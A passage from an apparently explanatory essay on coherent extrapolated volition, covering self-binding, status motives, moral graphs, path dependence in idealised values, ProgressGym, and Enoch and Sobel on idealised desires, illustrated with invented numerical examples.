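A bank could look for the same thing by offering randomly chosen customers a savings account that stays locked until a date they choose and earns no more interest than an ordinary account. Customers who accepted would be giving up access to their money to keep themselves from spending it. If the customers who were offered the account saved more over the next year than those who weren't, the lock probably helped.

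Suppose the person who keeps 90 coins out of 100 had chosen the day before to sign away 50 of them to the stranger. On the impulsive reading, they signed because they expected to grab at the money. On the selfish reading, we have to assume that they also wanted something different the day before. But people can bind themselves against generosity too, for example by leaving their purse at home because they know they will pass a charity collector. Self-binding therefore shows that a person's desires conflict and that one side acted first, but not which side is right.

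Most self-binding also concerns stupid actions more than greedy ones. The saver protects their future from their own impatience. Better evidence about greed would come from what people do when they could take something from a stranger and get away with it.

Suppose returning a lost wallet takes 10 units of trouble, while keeping it brings the cash inside but also guilt worth 1.5 times the cash. If the wallet is empty, the finder feels no guilt and doesn't bother to return it. If it contains 50, keeping it is worth 50 − 75 = −25 and returning it is worth −10, so the finder returns it. For someone whose guilt is worth only half the cash, keeping the wallet is worth 50 − 25 = 25, and more cash makes keeping it more tempting.

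An experimenter could hand in wallets with different amounts of money at reception desks and count how many came back to their owners. If people cared only about money, fuller wallets should come back less often. If they came back more often, at least some people's dislike of stealing must grow faster than the temptation as the amount rises. Adding a key, which is useless to anyone but the owner, would help show whether the people given the wallets cared about the owner or only about not feeling like thieves.

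A high rate of return would show that the record contains honesty as well as greed, but not that people wanted to be more honest than they were. To find that out, one could ask people which traits they would most like to change in themselves, and see how honesty and compassion compare with traits such as anxiety or laziness. New Year's resolutions are a crude version of this survey, and they tend to be about health and money rather than kindness.

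If few people said they wanted to be more moral, the clause about being "more the people we wished we were" would do less to improve the extrapolated volition. But their answers would be ambiguous, because some people may not care about honesty while others may think they are already honest enough. A trader who believes his weights are only slightly off could hold a good standard and think he meets it. If he then saw an accurate account of what he had taken from each customer, he might start to want to change. His wish to be better would then come from knowing more about himself, so it could appear in the extrapolation even though it had not appeared in a survey.

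### Ideals as bids for status

People who say they want to be kinder may only want to look good. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about philosophy and AI safety, asks why so few people share his concern for preserving humanity's ability to do what is best once it learns what that is. He answers that the vast majority don't care about working out what is right through careful reasoning, and are playing status games instead. In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, he also discusses how such games distort morally important decisions. The economist Robin Hanson is well known for suspecting, more broadly, that people often act from selfish motives while sincerely believing their motives are nobler.

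This suspicion threatens the argument about rotten bastards. If people condemn greed to win admiration, their condemnation shows what their audience admires but not how they themselves want to live. A procedure that helped people become who they wished they were might then make monks more ascetic and traders more ruthless, since the two groups admire different things.

*A Solution to the Mysteries of Morality* (DeScioli and Kurzban, 2013) offers another unflattering account of moral condemnation, proposing that it helps bystanders choose the same side in a fight. Bystanders want to agree on a side because a divided crowd makes the fight more damaging. They could all support whoever has the higher status, but this would let powerful people exploit everyone else. If the proposal is right, we condemn a thief partly because we expect others to condemn him too, and our condemnation may be weak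 evidence that we would like to be less greedy.

But people may have more than one source of moral feeling. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* describes the brain as having dozens of innate drives, including one that produces compassion or spite towards other people and another that makes their approval rewarding. On this view, people have some direct concern for others as well as a wish to be admired.

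*Human Values Are Contingent*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives what it calls an oversimplified story of how some of this concern could have arisen. People can predict one another by using their own brains as a model, for example by imagining how it would feel to stub their own toe. An AI has no similar nervous system, so it can't start with this shortcut. The same ability also lets a torturer guess what will hurt most, so it can't explain kindness by itself.

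Even if the wish for status does explain how most people came by their ideals, they might still hold those ideals sincerely. A child may learn to play the piano to please her parents and end up loving music, and someone who first gave to charity to impress a friend may come to care about the people it helps. In philosophy, a debunking argument uses the origin of a belief to cast doubt on it. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider what evolutionary arguments of this kind mean for AI, and favour a parliamentary approach, in which several moral views share influence.

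Pretending to be kind would also be pointless if nobody cared whether other people were kind. So the pretence shows a widespread demand for kindness in others, like the traders' demand for one another's honesty. It doesn't prove that the people who want it are kind themselves, because even a selfish person would like to have kind neighbours.

Explanations based on status also risk explaining too much. If a man gives money publicly, one can say he wants admiration, and if he gives secretly, one can say he wants to admire himself. A testable version would predict that people give much less when nobody can find out. Status could also motivate the people who offer these explanations, since exposing other people's motives can win them admiration from their friends.

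An extrapolation could test whether a person would still want to be kind if nobody would ever know. If not, the person wants a reputation for kindness, and the procedure should treat the wish that way. A procedure based only on actions would have trouble telling the two wishes apart in anyone who was always observed.

### What "wiser" could mean

If ordinary ideals are so mixed, a better standard might come from the wisest people, or from the wisest version of each person. Samantha Atkins, a reader of the 2004 essay, suggested that the best volition might be rare and that most people might share it only once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky replied that he was trying to specify how to find out what people would decide once they were wise enough, and that the machine would have to start from people's present judgement of what wisdom is.

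To show why, he invents the word "flongy". You can't find out what "flongy" means by asking how you would define it if you were flongier, because you would already need to know what it means to tell which changes would make you flongier. "Wiser" has the same problem if we define it as whatever a wiser self would say it means.

Yudkowsky's solution is to begin with improvements that we can describe without using the word "wisdom", such as knowing more and thinking faster, and ask how you would define wisdom if you had them. The self who has become wiser by that definition can then revise it, and so can the next self. The procedure keeps track of how far it has moved from the actual person, and it may eventually reach a definition that no longer changes. Yudkowsky compares this to climbing a mountain from the foothills, because the extrapolation has to start from the present self and can't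 rely on wisdom it hasn't yet reached.

Suppose a trader gives other people's losses a weight of 0.2 and thinks a wiser man would give them 0.35. That wiser man thinks someone wiser again would choose 0.425, and each later increase is half the size of the one before. The weights approach 0.5, where the trader would see no reason to raise the weight further. Nobody has to know the final figure at the start, but each step depends on someone thinking he could be better.

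Another trader has a weight of 0.1 and thinks that this is exactly what wisdom requires. His definition is stable before the procedure begins, and so is that of a Caligula who admires himself. Reaching a stable definition removes the circularity, but the definition may be stable only because the person is complacent. Knowledge and thought would have to unsettle such people before their ideals could improve.

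Yudkowsky strongly dislikes the alternative of giving wiser and kinder people more votes. He says that programmers who chose the test of wisdom would be taking over the world by proxy, and that trusting people who consider themselves wise would be no better. He also argues that if the best people alive were not good enough, the procedure would have to extrapolate them further. If it can do that, he sees no reason not to extrapolate everyone.

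### Asking people which values are wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked 500 Americans to judge one another's values a step at a time. The participants were chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Their judgments formed a "moral graph", a map with arrows pointing from each value to ones that people considered wiser in a particular situation.

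They define a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing, leaving out anything that matters only as a means to something else. When you choose a restaurant to catch up with an old friend in, you check that it is open, but only because you need to get in. You may also look for somewhere quiet enough for an intimate conversation, and that shows something you value. One value is wiser than another in a given situation if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value may clarify what mattered about the old one, or balance it against something else that matters.

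This definition avoids the "flongy" problem because it describes a particular kind of change and doesn't refer to an ideally wise judge. It also doesn't require a final theory of right and wrong, since each comparison concerns only two values in one kind of situation.

Each participant picked one of three questions someone might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from the parent of a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework, and the third from someone asking which weapons the rioters of 6 January used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what a good answer should take into account. If the participant gave a slogan, the chatbot asked what good thing it protected, or about a time they had lived by it or someone they admired. The chatbot summarised the interview on a card listing what the participant attended to, and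 97% of participants reached this step.

GPT-4 also wrote short stories about people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in them had become wiser. When a majority said yes, Klingefjord and colleagues drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. After they merged duplicates, the graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The process took a typical participant about 15 minutes.

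They used PageRank, the method that Google's founders developed to rank web pages, to find the wisest values. Suppose 30 people say that value A is wiser than B, and 10 people say that D is wiser than A. If we count votes, A wins with 30 to D's 10. PageRank instead ranks values by how often a traveller would visit them if he usually moved from each value to a wiser one but sometimes jumped to a value at random. With the usual settings, he spends about 47% of the time at D, 34% at A and 18% at B. D wins because the 30 people who preferred A to B also indirectly support D.

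Klingefjord and colleagues hoped this method would let expertise rise to the top without anyone deciding in advance who the experts were. In the abortion case, they found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. These participants most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy", which came up in 22% of those conversations. As more people took part, this value rose to first place by PageRank but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes. This is encouraging, but it concerns one value in one debate, and relevant experience is only a rough proxy for wisdom.

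About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. Klingefjord and colleagues also showed people their own value's position between one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise, and 89% agreed that the position was fair. An appendix describes these people as endorsing the wiser value ahead of their own, which is a stronger claim, because someone could accept the position as fair and still prefer their own value.

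The experiment gives some support to the idea that people hold standards better than their first reactions. In the abortion case, the respondent whose answer Klingefjord and colleagues' program rated most ideological called abortion murder and said the girl should do what Jesus would want. The interview turned this answer into a value, and the value that others judged wisest in the same part of the graph was about the girl's own faith and conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues think this gets past a slogan to what the person cares about. But someone who really believes that abortion is murder might feel that the process had changed the subject, since their belief was about the foetus.

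Another weakness is that Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write stories that made each change in values look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been responding to persuasive writing. They acknowledge this risk and suggest using real people's accounts of how their values changed. One could also write a second story in which someone moves between the same two values in the opposite direction, and show it to half of the participants. If most of them still thought the person had become wiser, the original arrow would be very weak evidence that one value is wiser than the other.

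Klingefjord and colleagues contrast their method with CEV, which they say treats people as black boxes and infers their wishes from their behaviour. That describes inverse reinforcement learning better than it describes Yudkowsky's essay, in which the machine models people's minds. But an advantage of their graph is that anyone can read it and trace a value back to the conversations that produced it. They hope that a superintelligence could one day add new values and arrows to the graph, which would be a form of Yudkowsky's extrapolation in which people can check each step.

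When they wrote the paper, they had not yet finished training a model on a moral graph and didn't know how well the method would work in countries with very different cultures.

The experiment has a more basic limitation for the problem of greed, because the participants were deciding how a chatbot should advise somebody else and none of them stood to gain or lose by the answer. The interview also looked for things that people honour or cherish and set aside what was merely useful to them, which would have left much of ordinary greed out of the graph. A harder test would ask landlords and tenants how a chatbot should advise a landlord who could raise the rent. Klingefjord and colleagues expect that some conflicts, in which one side can win only if the other loses, will have no value that both sides accept as wiser. The graph's arrows would then form a circle, and for such cases the researchers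 suggest holding a vote or building a separate model for each side.

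## Would different ways of extrapolating reach the same result?

Extrapolating even one person's volition can produce conflicting results. What someone ends up wanting may depend on the order in which he learns, reflects and reforms himself, which is called path dependence. If it is common, there may be no single answer to what a person would want under better conditions.

### The same improvements in a different order

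A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A trader gives other people's losses a weight of 0.2 against his own gain, and he can improve himself in two ways. "Reform" moves his weight halfway to his ideal of 1, where other people count as much as he does. "Tidying up" removes half-measures by rounding his weight to 0 if it is below 0.5 and to 1 otherwise.

| Order | Start | After one change | After both |
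|---|---|---|---|
| Reform, then tidy up | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Tidy up, then reform | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both changes resemble part of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Reform follows the trader's wish to be a better man, and he might tidy up his values if he thought for longer and could not justify caring about strangers only a little. But if he tidies up first, he discards this weak concern as an inconsistency before reform can strengthen it. Neither the man who reforms first nor the man who tidies up first has made an error of fact or logic. Asking them which order was right would not help much, because each would probably recommend the order that gave him his present values.

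Further reflection might bring the two versions back together, since the one at 0.5 would reach 1 if he tidied up again. But suppose reform moves a weight only 40% of the way to the ideal. If the trader starts with reform, he moves from 0.2 to 0.52, and tidying then takes him to 1, where he stays. If he starts with tidying, he drops to 0, reform raises him to 0.4, tidying returns him to 0, and the cycle repeats forever.

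Agreement between people does not rule out path dependence. Suppose 100 traders start with different weights, all at least 0 but below 0.5. Under the original rules, reforming and then tidying up brings them all to 1, while tidying up and then reforming brings them all to 0.5. A machine that used either order alone would find the traders in perfect agreement and might conclude that it had found the only answer.

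The order matters more for some decisions than for others. Suppose the trader gains 10 by cheating and his customers lose 40. At a weight of 0.2, he feels their loss as only 8, so he cheats. The improved versions, with weights of 0.5 and 1, would feel it as 20 and 40, so both would stop. If the customers lose 15, the version at 0.5 feels the loss as 7.5 and keeps cheating, while the version at 1 feels it as 15 and stops. A procedure that acted only where the two routes agreed could still rule out the more harmful cheating.

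This is close to what Yudkowsky wants. He would have the machine extrapolate both ways, count the difference as spread, and leave options open where the results do not converge. If people's volitions failed to cohere, he would also let it try a second order of evaluation, as long as it searched only a few possibilities and someone checked the answer. But the machine would never try a second order for the 100 traders, because they agree under whichever order comes first.

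Yudkowsky also accepts that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different "self-consistent attractors". An attractor is a state that a process moves towards from many starting points and then stays in. He doesn't much mind which one humanity reaches, as long as it is a good place to live, but the designer still has to choose which definition to start from.

### Reasons to expect agreement

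Many disagreements about what to do come from disagreements about facts. Two councillors who both want fewer road deaths may disagree about a speed limit because they expect it to have different effects, and may agree once they know its effect. Yudkowsky therefore expects "knew more" to increase agreement, and "thought faster" to do the same where people disagree because one of them has solved a problem badly. Other disagreements come from impulses that would matter less if we were the people we wish we were.

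Becoming a better person could also make someone more predictable. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, you can't decide whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City, but if you were nicer you would predictably move to Australia. He admits that the change could instead make you less predictable. If you are unsure what kind of person to become, that one uncertainty may affect millions of later decisions.

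CEV doesn't need everyone to agree about everything. A machine might be unable to predict what any particular person would want, but still assign a 99% probability to between 78% and 82% of people supporting a measure. Yudkowsky guesses that agreement is most likely where the need is most obvious, which is one reason he wants the machine to provide emergency aid and leave most of the future to people.

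Simple addition can show why he thinks benevolent wishes reinforce one another while hatreds cancel out. Imagine four nations of 25 people each. In each nation, 24 people give their own nation's welfare a weight of +1 and one other nation's a weight of −1, and the remaining person gives every nation +1. If each nation is the target of exactly one other, its total is 24 − 24 + 4 = 4, so four kind people out of a hundred are enough to make every nation's total positive.

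But if three of the nations all hate the fourth, the fourth nation's total is 24 − 72 + 4 = −44. Yudkowsky's examples include India and Pakistan, where he describes hatred on both sides. When most people despise the same minority, their hatred adds up just as love does. CEV then depends on the hatred weakening as people learn more and become more like the people they wish they were.

The most general reason to expect agreement is that people have similar brains and needs. Someone from another culture still fears pain, loves their children and resents unfair treatment. This makes it more likely that two people would understand each other after long reflection, but greedy people can have identical psychology and still want incompatible things. For example, identical twins might come into conflict over a diamond because their similarity makes both of them want it.

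### Reasons to expect different endpoints

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised the problem of multiple endpoints on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, a year after Yudkowsky's essay. In *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, Goertzel (2005) hypothesizes that very intelligent minds tend to settle into a small number of attractors, and that which one a person reaches depends fairly sensitively on the environment where they grow wiser. He claims only that nobody knows these hypotheses are false.

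If both are true, a procedure could count how often people reach each attractor across all plausible environments, and follow the most common. Goertzel is not at all comfortable with deciding humanity's future this way. One reason to share his discomfort is that the result can depend on which environments someone counts as plausible, even when the people are the same. Suppose that in peaceful environments 70% of people end up generous and 30% guarded, while in dangerous ones 20% end up generous and 80% guarded. If half the environments are peaceful, guardedness wins by 55% to 45%. If two-thirds are peaceful, generosity wins by about 53% to 47%.

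He also considers dividing the universe among the attractors in proportion to how often people reach them, but notes that possibly none of the resulting minds would want this. He suggests instead letting people study the results of one extrapolation, then extrapolating the wishes of these better-informed people, and repeating until successive results roughly agree. The method is meant to correct approximations, since later extrapolations would just repeat the original if it were perfectly accurate.

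Goertzel likes that this would keep living people involved in the decision. But the results might also stop changing because people believed the first one and changed their wishes to match. For a related reason, Yudkowsky thinks people should work out their own philosophies. If they got used to asking their volitions instead, a machine that extrapolated them might find only people who would ask their volitions.

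In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith calls the belief that people would agree after reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He starts from Yudkowsky's own argument about AI, that reality corrects a mind's false beliefs, because predictions based on them fail, but nothing similar corrects its aims. A mind that resolves its inner conflicts could therefore settle on any of a huge number of consistent goals. Carlsmith asks which part of this doesn't apply to people, who also have many conflicting drives and resolve them in ways that depend on small details.

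He grants that people start out much more like one another than like an AI. But he asks how much similarity is enough, and some of his examples suggest that small differences could matter a great deal. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care mainly about reducing suffering. They would agree about most everyday choices. But if each group could rearrange the universe, the classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss and the negative utilitarians would prefer it empty.

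Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, who likens moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city and then separate for distant towns. On this view, people's moral systems agree about ordinary cases because everyone learned morality from roughly the same ones. That people agree about theft and charity is then poor evidence that they would agree about situations nobody has met, and an extrapolation from human volitions might have to decide many such situations.

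He also points out that much of what people value is partial. They want pleasure and status for themselves, and good lives for their families and communities. He sees no argument yet that these attachments would fade with reflection, or that people would get enough for themselves and turn to the common good. This worry is harder to dismiss because a person could be selfish and perfectly consistent.

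Carlsmith thinks that very many people, given unlimited power, would produce a future far better than one full of paperclips. He finds several premises of the pessimistic argument questionable, and he doesn't conclude that nobody can trust anyone else. He also mentions that people might notice path dependence and deliberately avoid ways of reflecting whose results depend on accident, but he counts this as another convenient hypothesis about where reflection leads.

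How far to extrapolate therefore matters as well as whether to do it. People might first come closer together as they dropped false beliefs and obvious confusions, then move apart as they took their remaining differences to extremes. If so, a modest extrapolation would give a more dependable answer than an unlimited one, and Yudkowsky's limits on acting at long distance would have a second justification. Several endpoints could also be acceptable, since people might disagree about which excellent future they liked best while all preferring any of them to the present.

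### Living together without agreeing

People might manage even if they would never converge. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, think that societies work despite disagreements "that cannot be argued away", because people have ways of settling conflicts. Neighbours who will never agree about loud music, for example, can still keep to quiet hours. Leibo and colleagues reject the view that a society has one deep, perhaps hidden, objective and that every disagreement comes down to misunderstanding.

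They cite Yudkowsky's essay as an example of the view they reject. This is a little unfair, since he lists "There is nothing which humanity can be said to 'want'" among the possible results of an extrapolation. But they are right that many people hope for a hidden consensus, and that a group acting on this hope may end up imposing its own values on others.

Their argument also leaves some room for convergence. Societies can function without agreement, but none has ever had the knowledge or the time for thought that people would have under CEV, and people who had both might agree. A way of settling conflicts can also be stable without being good. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that shared standards of behaviour are often arbitrary and can keep bad behaviour in place. For example, the 100 traders who agree to cheat villagers avoid conflict among themselves at the villagers' expense.

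*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at several universities and AI companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also does without a single endpoint. The researchers want AI systems to help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. They describe flourishing as several attractors, which can differ between cultures and individuals, and they want people and communities to decide which to pursue. A user could ask the system to help align today's choices with a long-term goal, but the system should not choose that goal.

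International surveys have found some common elements of a good life, such as close social ties, as well as trade-offs that vary from place to place. We would expect this partial agreement if people shared a psychology but had different histories. Even if everyone needs friends, they might not all give friendship the same importance relative to work or religion.

Letting people write their own goals works best when those goals mostly affect the people who write them. If a landlord's idea of flourishing depends on charging higher rent, his goal also affects his tenants. Laukkonen and colleagues require their systems to be safe and cooperative as well as helpful, which would rule out some greedy goals, but the landlord and his tenants may disagree about what cooperation requires. The approach avoids having to find one ideal life, but conflicts over shared resources still need a common rule.

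### Archimedes and the modern American

As cousin_it recalls in the LessWrong post *Two questions about CEV that worry me*, one justification for CEV was that extrapolating from Archimedes of Syracuse and from a twenty-first-century American should give similar results. The post asks whether this assumes that values have changed mostly through progress rather than drift, meaning change with no tendency to improve. Modern values look good by modern standards, but we would also have approved of any other values that history had left us with.

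Drift can look like steady progress. Suppose that each century a society tosses a coin and raises or lowers the weight it gives to strangers by 0.1. The typical gap between two centuries then grows with the square root of the number of tosses between them. People looking back would typically differ by 0.4 from the society of sixteen centuries earlier, by 0.2 from that of four centuries earlier, and by 0.1 from that of the previous century. History would seem to them to have been approaching their own views, and people in any other century would have had the same impression.

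Our approval of moral change is therefore very weak evidence that the change was an improvement. Earlier people's disapproval is also weak evidence that it was not. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but he thinks most would recoil from marriages between black and white people, and some might then wonder whether abolition had been a good idea. He says that something about the far future is guaranteed to horrify us too, because things will get better. But we would also be horrified if things got worse or merely became different.

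In a reply to cousin_it about how values changed, a commenter called jimrandomh argues that people use many of the same methods to work out what is true and what is right. People have become much better at answering factual questions, so he infers that these methods have improved and that some of the improvement should carry over to morality. He suggests rejecting a value if it survives only through historical accident and habit, and if any society without it would refuse it after hearing it explained.

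DanArmak, another commenter, objects that people often keep a value after understanding where it came from. Many believers know they would worship a different god if another family had raised them, yet they worship their own just as sincerely. Such values might survive any amount of knowledge, so Archimedes and the American could be fully informed and still disagree.

One test would be whether people who hear both sides usually move in the same direction. If slaveholders who listened to former slaves had often changed their minds, while abolitionists who listened to slaveholders seldom did, random drift would be a poor explanation. The comparison would have to allow for threats, rewards and fashion, which can also push everyone in one direction, but it would still be better evidence than our liking the result.

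The commenter Vaniver thinks too much convergence could also be a problem. If a procedure gave similar results for Archimedes, a brain-damaged murderer and a chimpanzee, it would be hard to see why it needed any of them as a starting point. Nisan, another commenter, replies that a chimpanzee's extrapolated volition would differ from ours, because ours depends on what human minds have in common. It seems that defenders of CEV should hope the result changes when the procedure starts with a different kind of mind, but not when it starts with a human from a different society, such as Archimedes. No one knows whether any procedure could do exactly this.

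### Predicting the next century's values

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns the history of moral change into a test for AI. The researchers worry that chatbots trained on present-day opinions will reinforce present-day blind spots and make them harder for societies to outgrow. They want AI systems to learn how values have changed and to account for future change.

The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century, including books, laws and newspapers. For each century, they trained a separate copy of two sizes of Llama 3, Meta's language model, on that century's texts. This gave 18 models, two for each of nine centuries, which stand in for the people of the time. They measured each model's values by asking it thousands of questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews, and summarised its answers as 19 numbers.

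Qiu and colleagues set a program three kinds of task:

- In the "Follow" task, it has to keep up with people's values as they change from century to century.
- In the "Predict" task, it sees the values of successive centuries and gets credit for coming close to those of later ones.
- In the "Coevolve" task, its answers also influence the simulated people, and the score depends on how close their values come to those of later centuries in real history.

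Predicting future values is extrapolation in the statistical sense of continuing a series. We could still learn something about progress and drift from good predictions. If each change in values had been decided by a coin toss, the best forecast for the next century would be this century's values. A program that reliably beat that forecast would show that moral change has a pattern.

It would not show that the pattern is one of improvement, because the scoring counts later values as better. Qiu and colleagues define moral progress as improvement in moral beliefs and practices, such as the abolition of slavery, but they measure it by similarity to later values. Under the Coevolve formula, simulated people whose values at one step had a similarity of 1 to one century's values and 0 to all the others' would earn 1 point if that century was the thirteenth and 9 if it was the twenty-first. If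 a cruel empire had conquered the world in 1900 and written most of the later books, the same formula would reward the simulated people for coming to share its values.

The experiment has other weaknesses as a test of convergence. Nine centuries provide only eight changes to learn from, all from one history, so they can't show whether another history would have led to the same values. The model of the thirteenth century also began as a copy of Llama 3, which had already been trained on a lot of modern writing, so it may still reflect some modern opinions. These problems matter less for the Follow task, where the aim is only to keep up with changing opinion.

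### Could anything count against the proposal?

Critics of CEV can find it hard to argue against, because when they describe a terrible world that people might choose, a defender can reply that people who knew more and thought faster would not choose it, so the extrapolation must have gone wrong. Yudkowsky's essay sometimes invites this complaint. He says the procedure would find any moral argument that would convince everyone who heard it with an open mind, and that if some sacred text is truly the source of all goodness, its believers are "covered".

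Part of the answer is that CEV is a proposal about what to aim for, like "build a bridge that doesn't fall down." If a bridge falls, an engineer can always say that it wasn't the bridge anyone meant. This doesn't make the aim bad, but it gives no reason to believe that anyone can build such a bridge. Similarly, the definition of CEV gives no reason to believe that an extrapolation would produce anything good.

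Reasons of that kind have to come from claims about people, and those claims can be false. Yudkowsky names several ways the proposal could fail. Humanity's wishes might not cohere, or might be too unpredictable for a machine to extrapolate. The machine might be unable to predict human moral judgements at all. He also considers a selfish majority like the one in Arbital's scenario, made up of 80% of people. He calls this "a real possibility" and doesn't redefine volition to rule it out.

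A failed extrapolation would be hard to recognise. TheOtherDave, replying to cousin_it, asks how to tell a working extrapolator from one with a few subtle bugs, since a correct result may be something nobody currently wants. He imagines someone reading the machine's plan and finding that everyone will have to walk around with watermelons on their feet. The machine replies that people would want this if they had enough time to think together about footwear.

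Yudkowsky suggests that a Last Judge might look at the outcome once before the machine acts, and answer only yes or no. The Judge could stop the watermelons, but a Judge from 1800 might also have stopped racial equality because it too looked horrifying. Treating horror as proof of a bug may therefore block moral progress, while ignoring it may let a broken machine pass. TheOtherDave guesses that supporters would rely on building the machine so carefully that they knew it was correct, in which case they would have to justify the method rather than the result.

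Parts of the method can be tested with ordinary experiments. Researchers could have a program predict what a thousand people will want after learning certain facts or thinking for a year, and then wait and ask them. A program that failed this test should not be trusted with longer extrapolations, though one that passed might still get those wrong. Researchers could also test for path dependence by giving half the group arguments for generosity and then an exercise in making their principles consistent, and giving the other half the same material in the opposite order. If the two halves ended up with different values, real people would show the same path dependence as the toy calculation.

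## Is the idealised volition found in people or supplied by the designer?

A correct prediction of what people will want after a year of thought is a discovery about those people. But the designer of the extrapolation procedure decided that a year of thought would improve them, and that a year of prayer or of getting rich would not. The designer makes many such decisions, and any of them may put the designer's own values into the result. A designer who presents those values as what other people would want under better conditions is projecting.

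### Two givers and two designers

Suppose Anna and Ben each have 100 coins, keep 90 and send 10 to a stranger. Anna is ashamed the next morning, and has said for years that she would like to share equally. Ben is content, and stays content after a friend explains how poor the stranger is. Two designers, Clara and Omar, try to work out how much Anna and Ben would each keep under better conditions. Clara believes that everyone should share equally, and Omar believes that people should do as they like with their own money.

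| | Coins Anna would keep | Coins Ben would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Clara projects | 50 | 50 |
| Omar projects | 90 | 90 |
| Either of them reconstructs | 50 | 90 |

If the designer, Clara or Omar, reconstructs the giver's volition, the answer depends only on whether the giver is Anna or Ben. If the designer projects their own volition instead, the answer changes with the designer and is the same for either giver.

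An idealisation is a justified reconstruction of a person's volition if the person accepts the corrections, the corrections rest on evidence about that person, and a designer with different values would reach the same result. It is projection if the corrections come from the designer's idea of a good person and would be the same for anyone.

Acceptance is easy to fake. A drug that made Ben generous would probably also make him glad he had taken it, so the present Ben should be the one who accepts the correction, after an explanation he can follow. It must also be possible for the evidence to count against the correction. If Clara takes Anna's shame as a sign that Anna wants to share, and Ben's contentment as a sign that he is hiding his shame, nothing Ben does could change her mind. Agreement between designers is stronger evidence when they have little else in common, because two who learned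 their ethics from the same teacher may share a prejudice.

Even the last row of the table depends on the normative assumption that what Anna thinks the next morning outweighs what she did the night before. People with very different values might accept this assumption because it leaves the decision to Anna. Reconstruction is therefore a matter of degree. The less a result depends on premises that other designers would reject, the stronger the case that it belongs to the person.

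Projection isn't always bad ethics. Clara may be right that Ben ought to share. Her mistake is to say that he wants to.

### A watch with a dying battery

On full-information accounts, a person's good depends on what that person wants, but only informed wants count. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, challenged defenders of these accounts to justify that restriction. In his reply, Sobel reports that Enoch compares the restriction to repairing a watch. We change the battery because we want the watch to show the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. But if it were noon whenever the watch showed noon, the watch would be right even with a dying battery, and nobody would have a reason to change it.

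If the diamond is good for Fred because he wants it, his wants can't be wrong about what is good for him. A philosopher who improves those wants seems to be using them to detect a value that was already there, in which case value doesn't depend on wants. A designer has the same difficulty, because if the improvements are meant to bring people's wants closer to an independent standard, the designer must have found that standard somewhere other than in their wants.

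An obvious answer is that improved wants give more sensible results, since Fred is better off with box B. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but says a theory needs more in its favour than the right answers. He thinks these philosophers start with actual wants, find some of the results implausible, and patch the theory by idealising. A designer who adjusted a procedure until its results looked right would end up with a copy of their own opinions.

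Enoch also considers Lewis's observation that people who are unsure about something try to imagine it more fully. He thinks the best explanation is that they believe, perhaps wrongly, in an independent value that imagination helps them to see. But he accepts that a philosopher could admit that ordinary thinking about value is confused, and offer informed wants as a replacement that keeps its worthwhile parts. Sobel points out that Lewis, Brandt and Railton all offered their theories in roughly this spirit, so the concession weakens Enoch's challenge a good deal.

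*Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, gives a different reason to idealise. The post rejects the view that an act is wrong for you whenever you disapprove of it. On that view everyone's moral attitudes are already correct, so nobody could make moral progress and reflection would be pointless. This is a good reason to distinguish what people approve of from what is right, but it doesn't tell us how to idealise their attitudes. A generous person's attitudes would also count as mistaken if we judged them by what a greedier version of that person would approve of.

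### Wanting a thing as it is

Sobel answers that information serves to show people what their options are really like, and that this purpose requires no independent standard of value. The woman who wanted to marry her high-school sweetheart, for example, wanted the marriage as she falsely imagined it. Informed desires, he says, are "more genuinely for their object". So the philosopher who informs a desire is only making sure that it is for the real option and not an imaginary one.

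He also answers the charge of rigging with his ice-cream test, which researchers can run double-blind so that nobody, including its designer, knows which result would suit them. And anyone who wanted to rig a theory of value would be unlikely to choose full information, because critics complain that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want. This is a fair defence of philosophers, but it is less reassuring about a machine. If nobody can check what fully informed people would want, nobody will notice if the machine uses its designer's guess instead.

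Sobel also disputes the starting point of the challenge. Enoch argues that these philosophers have reason to begin with a person's actual wants, because they want the person's good to suit that person and not be alien to them. Sobel replies that we don't feel alienated when we learn that we would like butter pecan ice cream, and that a person would be strange to refuse to ask the locals about restaurants for fear of acquiring alien desires. On his view, it is enough that the person's own nature responds when they see the options accurately.

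A more cautious position, which Sobel attributes to Donald Hubin, counts only what people already want for its own sake and uses information to find the means. Fred wants a diamond for its own sake and wants box A only as a means, so we can correct his request without inventing a new desire for him. If Fred is disappointed by something he thought he wanted, that is a sign that he never wanted it for its own sake. Sobel says Enoch would ask for a justification here too, because the position still favours some actual desires over others.

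A comparison with colour is another way to meet the challenge. Even if a coat is red only because it looks red to people, daylight can still be a better condition for judging its colour than a street lamp, which can make red look brown. But people settled on daylight partly because nearly all of them compare colours in it. They haven't settled on any one condition for judging how to live, and a monk and a trader would propose different ones.

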